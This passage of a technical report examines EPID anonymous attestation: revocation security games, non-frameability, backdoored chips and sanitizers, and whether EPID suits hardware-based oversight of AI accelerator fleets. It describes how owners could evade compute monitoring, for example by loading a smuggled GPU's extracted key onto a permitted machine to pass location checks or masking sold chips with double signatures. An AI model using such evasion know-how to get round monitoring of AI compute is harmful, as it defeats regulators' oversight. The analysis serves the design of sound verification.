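In 2021, Olivier Sanders and Jacques Traoré dropped the assumption of a trusted manager and defined security for the case in which the attacker writes the list. Jeudy and Sanders explain that requiring a trusted party is restrictive in practice and contradicts the decentralised purpose of EPID. In the 2021 model, each verifier may keep its own list, though a central list is still possible.

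In their definition, Brickell and Li (2010) forbid the attacker to list the signature it is trying to trace. This rule is useless if the attacker can invent entries, because the attacker could list a disguised version of the signature's tag. For example, squaring both halves of the tag (3, 2) gives (9, 4), which appears in no signature. The chip with f = 7 still computes 9^7 = 4 and stops. The newer game therefore uses the chip's own test to determine whether the list revokes that chip, regardless of where the entries came from.

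The attacker, who also holds the issuer's secret key, proceeds as follows:

1. It has honest chips join the group and requests signatures against lists of its choice. For each request, the game picks a random chip that the list does not revoke.
2. It can hand in any of these signatures and receive the secret key of the chip that made it.
3. It names two signatures, a message and a list. The game stops if the list revokes either signature's maker or if the attacker already has either chip's key.
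4. The game signs the message with one of the two chips, and the attacker has to say which.

The attacker names signatures instead of chips because it does not know which chip answered which request.

Brickell and Li's 2007 protocol fails this test. The attacker takes the tag from the first signature, shifts it by a known d and submits the result as the only entry on a list. Neither chip matches it. When the new signature arrives, the attacker checks whether V = W·U^d and knows the answer, provided the two signatures came from different chips. The 2010 game does not allow this attack, because every list entry must come from a signature.

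The stronger definition requires a scheme to hide the signer's secret whatever pair is on the list, so the chip does not need to know where an entry came from. Jeudy and Sanders count Sanders and Traoré's constructions among the efficient schemes for classical groups, and they adopted the 2021 model for their own scheme. In that model, the secret hidden in an invented entry may be very large, which would magnify any rounding error left by the technique their security proof relies on. They therefore needed a technique that leaves no error, which is one reason their tags have two parts.

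Letting verifiers write their own lists also limits how widely a false entry can block a chip. An entry on a central list can shut the chip out of every service, while an entry on one service's list can block it only from that service, which can turn visitors away anyway. The threat to privacy is not limited to one service, because services can share tags.

### Framing an honest chip

Framing means getting an honest chip excluded through a signature it did not make. A verifier that keeps its own revocation list has little need to frame a chip, because it can list the chip's real signatures. Framing matters when the verifier is honest and an attacker wants to trick it into revoking someone else's chip.

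The usual definition of unforgeability does not rule this out. It says that nobody without an unrevoked key can produce a valid signature. But an attacker may have a perfectly good key and need only a valid signature of its own in which the part that goes on the list matches the target's secret. Jeudy and Sanders credit Liqun Chen and the co-authors of the 2024 hash-based scheme with identifying the missing property, non-frameability. They define it with the following game:

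1. The attacker receives the issuer's secret key, so it can certify any secret it likes.
2. It has the game create honest chips, asks them for signatures and extracts the keys of some of them.
3. It submits a signature, which has to be valid even after the game has put all the extracted keys on the private-key revocation list.
4. It wins if an honest chip whose key it has not extracted would recognise the signature as its own, although that chip never made it.

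The definition of non-frameability is strict because it gives the attacker the issuer's key. No scheme can stop a corrupt issuer from admitting new chips and signing with them, but non-frameability requires that adding these signatures to the revocation list never excludes an honest chip.

In classical EPID, a tag (B, K) matches a chip with the secret f only if K = B^f, and a valid signature proves that the signer knows the exponent. To frame the chip, an attacker would have to find f by solving a discrete logarithm. Copying an old tag does not help. If an attacker with a certificate for the secret 4 puts the tag (3, 2) into a signature, the proof fails because 3^4 is 12, not 2.

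The tag (1, 1) is an exception that the 2007 paper does not rule out. Since 1^f = 1 for every f, every chip that checked a list containing this tag would find a match and stop, so listing it would shut them all out. A corrupted chip can produce the tag by choosing B = 1, and its signature would pass the manager's check, which only requires B and K to belong to the group. A revoked chip could also use B = 1 to get around revocation, because the tag would no longer tie the secret in its certificate to the one in its proof of non-revocation. An honest chip practically never picks this base, so an implementation can reject it.

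*Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID* (Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, 2022) uses "non-frameability" for a related property of signatures with a named base. Under this property, even a corrupt issuer cannot make a signature that appears to come from the same chip as an honest chip's signature under that name. This protects the honest chip from a service's private blacklist, while the property in Jeudy and Sanders's game protects it from the signature revocation list.

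### When the chip itself is subverted

All these definitions assume that an honest chip follows the protocol. Its owner usually cannot confirm this, because the firmware is closed and the owner sees only the chip's inputs and outputs. Faonio and colleagues consider a backdoored chip that produces valid, normal-looking signatures but hides information in the numbers that should be random.

An attacker who planted the backdoor and can predict b, the random number that masks the chip's key f in its response, can calculate f from one signature. If the other masks are predictable too, he also gets the certificate. He can then recognise the chip's signatures and sign in its name, and if a verifier reports one of his signatures, the manager will revoke the owner's chip. This is not framing under the non-frameability game, because the attacker has the chip's key.

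Faonio and colleagues place another device, called a sanitizer, between the chip and the outside world. It could run on the same computer or on a company's network gateway, and it deals with three kinds of backdoor:

- If the chip hides information in its random numbers, the sanitizer removes it by randomising each signature again before passing it on.
- If the manufacturer has built in a secret that an attacker knows, the sanitizer adds randomness of its own when the chip joins the group, so that the final secret is different.
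- If the chip later switches to a built-in secret, the sanitizer notices, because the chip has to attach a proof that it is still using the secret with which it joined. The sanitizer checks this proof and removes it from the signature.

Randomising signatures could not deal with a switched secret. A verifier must be able to recognise signatures made with any key on the private-key revocation list, so anyone who knows a chip's key can recognise its signatures, even after repeated randomisation.

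An older approach splits the signing key between the chip and its host. Both must take part in every signature, and the user must trust the host. This suits a separate security chip, but in SGX the protected part and the main processor are on the same silicon and come from the same manufacturer. A sanitizer can be elsewhere and come from another company. It also holds no secrets, so an attacker who reads its memory learns nothing useful.

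The sanitizer becomes a new party to trust. It handles each signature last and could itself hide information there, so even an honest chip is anonymous only if its sanitizer is honest too. A dishonest sanitizer cannot forge signatures or frame an honest chip. In a longer version of the paper, Faonio and colleagues suggest passing signatures through several sanitizers, which would work if at least one had good randomness unknown to the attacker. The published version leaves the design of such a protocol to future work.

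By Faonio and colleagues' count, their scheme's signatures are shorter than EPID's when the list has seven or more entries, despite the extra protection. For a list of n entries, a signature has 28 + 2n group elements, compared with 8 + 5n in EPID. With 200 entries, it has 428 elements instead of 1,008.

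## What the costs would mean for fleets of AI chips

AI accelerators are the chips that train and run AI models, and most of them are graphics processing units (GPUs). Data centres hold thousands of these chips, and several proposals would have the chips prove to regulators or foreign governments where they are and what they compute. EPID would suit them only if its costs were acceptable and someone needed the chips to be anonymous.

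### How AI accelerators attest today

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI accelerators, gives a GPU its own key and certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) introduces attestation using the same model, in which a device has a unique key pair and a certificate from its vendor.

The GPU signs a nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service compares the measurements with reference values and returns a signed token. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the token records the hardware model, the driver version, whether debugging is on, and an identifier called the universal entity ID.

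Attestation through NVIDIA's service is not anonymous. In the privacy notice in its *Introduction* to the service, NVIDIA says it collects IP addresses and certificates that "uniquely identify your GPU", so it can see when and from where each chip attests through the service.

NVIDIA revokes a chip by revoking its certificate. A verifier sends the certificate's identifier to a status service, which NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes as real-time, and learns whether the certificate is good, revoked or unknown. The token also gives the reason for a revocation and includes a warning if the certificate is only on hold. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises a user whose GPU fails this check to stop using the device or software and get a replacement.

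The chip does no extra work, and the answer is equally short whether NVIDIA has revoked one certificate or 100,000. But verifiers depend on NVIDIA for it. An Intel attestation service can check a GPU's evidence locally but still gets the certificate status from NVIDIA. For sites without an internet connection, NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a local product that stores copies of the status data. A stored copy can be out of date, like an old revocation list.

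### What oversight proposals ask for

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs. This processor could certify that training a model took less than a given amount of computation without revealing the exact amount or how the developer trained it.

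Such a statement hides the chip's work but not necessarily its identity. Their location check is closer to anonymous attestation. A chip contacts a server at a known place, possibly without identifying itself, and uses the delay to work out its distance from the server. It then tells the verifier only that it is in a permitted area. The chip could sign that statement with EPID.

The enclosure erases the chip's private key if someone opens it. Petrie and colleagues suggest operating licences that expire, so that an authority can refuse to renew the licence of an owner who breaks the rules. They consider this the only reliable remote off switch, because an owner could block a stop signal. Blocking an EPID revocation list would not help the owner, because a chip that never receives the list cannot produce a valid signature for that list.

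However, an expired licence does not invalidate a stolen attestation key. The licence controls what the chip may do, while a thief who has copied the key can sign false statements on any computer.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, want each chip to sign with a unique key. A registry would hold the public keys, so a verifier could compare an attestation with an ownership record. Their privacy concerns are mainly about trade secrets, military work and government surveillance. They note that an owner could extract a key and load it onto another chip, which would answer location checks while the original was somewhere else. Their main defence is to make extraction harder, for instance by deriving an encryption key from tiny variations in the enclosure, so damaging the enclosure makes the protected data unreadable. With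 a registry of named keys, revoking a stolen key would be simple once someone had identified it.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has a similar starting point. It treats privacy as a design goal but describes attestation as using "a unique cryptographic identity".

Some newer designs don't require trusted AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a computing cluster and the outside world. The taps hash all the data that passes, and an auditor can later demand the data behind a hash and have a secure facility check it. The AI chips need no attestation keys, so there are no keys to revoke.

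It works only for data centres that the auditor knows about. A reader of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online version of a related proposal by Cankaya, objected that governments would also have to track chips to find hidden data centres. The reply accepted the point but treated tracking as outside the proposal's scope. Unlinkable signatures would make this tracking harder.

### An illustrative fleet of one million chips

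Suppose a fleet has one million chips, the revocation manager has listed 1,000 signatures, and each chip attests once an hour. The fleet produces 24 million signatures a day. The table compares keeping the fleet in a single group with splitting it into 100 groups, each with 10,000 chips and ten listed signatures. The signature rows include only the proofs of non-revocation for the two classical formats, but whole signatures for the lattice scheme.

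| Data per day | 2007 scheme | Intel's later format | 2026 lattice scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures, one group | 15 TB | 3.8 TB | 134 TB |
| Signatures, 100 groups | 0.15 TB | 0.04 TB | 4.2 TB |
| Lists sent with every challenge, one group | 9.8 TB | 3.1 TB | 664 TB |
| Lists sent with every challenge, 100 groups | 0.1 TB | 0.03 TB | 6.6 TB |

(Jeudy and Sanders also round the size of a lattice signature to 5.31 MB. If a megabyte is one million bytes, this gives 127 TB a day instead of 134 TB.)

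The 15 TB leaves out the rest of each signature, which adds about 0.07 TB. Sending the revocation list takes more data than that. If each chip fetched a full copy once a day instead of receiving one with every challenge, the copies would total 0.4 TB in the 2007 scheme and 28 TB in the lattice scheme. Chips that fetched only new entries would download far less.

Dividing the fleet into 100 groups reduces the classical proofs by a factor of 100 but the lattice signatures only by a factor of about 32, because each lattice signature has a fixed part of 118 KB. Together, these fixed parts account for 2.9 TB of the remaining 4.2 TB.

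The example assumes the entries are spread evenly across the groups. An uneven spread would not change the total for the classical proofs, because each entry affects 10,000 chips whichever group it is in. But a chip in a group with 100 entries would have to send ten times as much proof data as a chip in a group with ten.

The table also leaves out computation. With the 2010 scheme and a single group, each chip would compute 3,000 exponentiations an hour for its proofs, which takes 0.3 seconds at 0.1 milliseconds each. The verifier would need about 56 processor cores running all day. No running times exist for the lattice scheme.

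These totals are large for a verifier but small for the data centres. Across the whole fleet, 134 TB a day averages about 12 gigabits per second, and each chip sends 5.6 MB an hour. The traffic would be a bigger problem at sites cut off from the internet, a security measure that O'Gara and colleagues say many frontier developers are pursuing. Storage could also become expensive, since a verifier that kept every lattice signature would accumulate about 49,000 TB a year.

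The overhead of the classical schemes therefore does not rule out anonymous attestation for such a fleet. Even the lattice scheme might be practical with small groups, if the chips could compute the signatures quickly enough.

### Few owners and regular schedules

EPID hides a chip among the other chips in its group. This is useful for someone with one laptop, because identifying the laptop usually identifies its owner. Ownership of AI accelerators is much more concentrated. O'Gara and colleagues write that only a handful of organisations work at the frontier of AI, typically using more than 100,000 advanced chips to train a system. If ten companies owned the million chips in the example, a verifier would have only ten possible owners to consider, even if all the chips were in one group.

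The group could reveal the owner. If the issuer formed groups of 10,000 in order of delivery, many groups would contain only one customer's chips. Random assignment would put about 1,000 of each company's chips in every group, but the network address a signature came from might still identify the data centre. To hide that address, the owners would have to send their signatures through a shared relay.

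A verifier can also use the attestation schedule to link signatures. If a chip attests at 17 minutes past every hour from the same address, the verifier can track it without breaking any cryptography. To prevent this, the relay would have to collect signatures over the whole hour and forward them in random order.

Regular attestation also makes refusals easy to notice, because the verifier knows when to expect an answer. Tracing a chip by its refusals takes seven rounds for 64 stored signatures, so with hourly attestation, a verifier that could identify the connection and choose the lists would finish in seven hours.

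However, a chip that knows when it must next attest can prepare its proofs in advance. Once the manager adds a signature to the revocation list, the chip that produced it fails its next hourly attestation.

### One chip or the whole server

A server often contains eight accelerators. If an attacker has had enough access to one of them to extract its key, the other seven are suspect. With identifiable certificates, an investigator can look up where the chip was installed and check the others. With EPID, each revocation-list entry excludes only the chip that made the listed signature. Excluding the whole server would require a signature from each of the eight chips, and nobody could tell from the signatures alone which chips shared a server.

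A separate security chip could instead attest for the whole server. This would reduce the proof data in the 2007 scheme from 15 TB a day to about 2 TB, and one revocation-list entry would exclude all eight accelerators. The security chip would also have to check that nobody had replaced any of the accelerators. NVIDIA already certifies some equipment larger than a single chip. Its *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists identity certificates for switch trays, which connect GPUs in its Vera Rubin systems.

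### What would make an attestation suspicious?

In Brickell and Li's example, investigators find a leaked content key and trace it to one signature. A similar method could work for AI models if a developer gave each attested chip a differently marked copy. If a copy leaked, the developer could use its mark to find the signature it was released for. But the leak would not prove that anyone had extracted the chip's key, because the copy could have leaked through other software.

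For most other kinds of evidence, the investigator starts with a chip, not a signature. Suppose customs officers find a smuggled GPU whose key is held by a computer in a permitted data centre, which has been using it to answer location checks. The signatures look normal because that computer is where it claims to be. With identifiable certificates, the manufacturer can use the GPU's serial number to revoke its certificate immediately. With EPID, the officers would have to get the GPU to sign something, which may be impossible if the attacker damaged it. The 2007 scheme's issuer revocation list could handle this case if the issuer had kept the joining record, but the 2010 scheme dropped that list.

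Anonymous signatures can also hide missing chips. Suppose an owner has registered 1,000 chips but secretly sold 50. With random bases, 50 of the remaining chips can each sign twice, and the verifier still receives 1,000 valid signatures. No key has leaked and every signature comes from a genuine chip, so there is nothing to revoke.

A named base shared by the whole fleet and changed every hour would expose this. The verifier would count 950 different values of K instead of 1,000, but could not link them to the next hour's values. If a thief and the original chip used the same key in the same hour, their K would appear twice, and the manager could add it to the revocation list. This would also lock out the original chip, but its key would no longer be trustworthy.

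The hourly base would not catch an owner who extracted a key and used it in place of a chip he had sold, because the verifier would still see one K, as expected. To detect this, someone would have to find the missing chip or inspect the data centre.

### The case for anonymity and the case for certificates

Anonymity would be most useful when the verifier is a rival government. A state might agree to prove that its chips follow certain rules but not want the other side to know which chips are in a military facility or when they move. The other side could track these movements through permanent identifiers even if the statements about the chips' work revealed nothing. Customers who rent cloud GPUs may also want to prevent two services from recognising the same machine.

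Certificates also let the manufacturer single out an owner. A manufacturer that knows which certificates belong to which customer could revoke all of one customer's certificates, perhaps under pressure from its government. In the 2010 EPID scheme, the manager can list only signatures it has obtained. This makes it harder to target a particular owner, but a verifier that knows where a signature came from can still pass it to the manager.

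The case for certificates is stronger in the oversight of large, registered fleets. The owner is usually known already, and the regulator often needs to establish that particular chips are still where they should be. Certificates make this easy and require sending much less data. If a signed report and its certificates took up 5 kB, the example fleet would send 0.12 TB a day, however many chips the manufacturer had revoked. Even at 30 kB, which allows for larger quantum-resistant signatures, the total would be 0.72 TB a day.

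Certificates also make old records more useful. Petrie and colleagues describe signed receipts that chips produce during training and later combine into a statement about the finished model. If an auditor later learns that a chip was compromised, the auditor can use its identifiable key to find the receipts it signed, whereas with EPID the auditor would need the chip's secret f. Intel moved SGX from EPID to identifiable keys, which suggests that anonymity is hard to justify even for hardware that once had it.

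A trusted intermediary could offer some privacy without EPID. For example, NVIDIA's service could check a chip's certificate and leave the identifier out of the token it issues. The verifier would then learn only that the chip was genuine and unrevoked, and NVIDIA could still revoke the chip by its certificate. But the intermediary could identify every chip, as could the Privacy CA that preceded DAA. A cloud customer might accept that, but a government that regarded NVIDIA as a company from a rival country probably would not.
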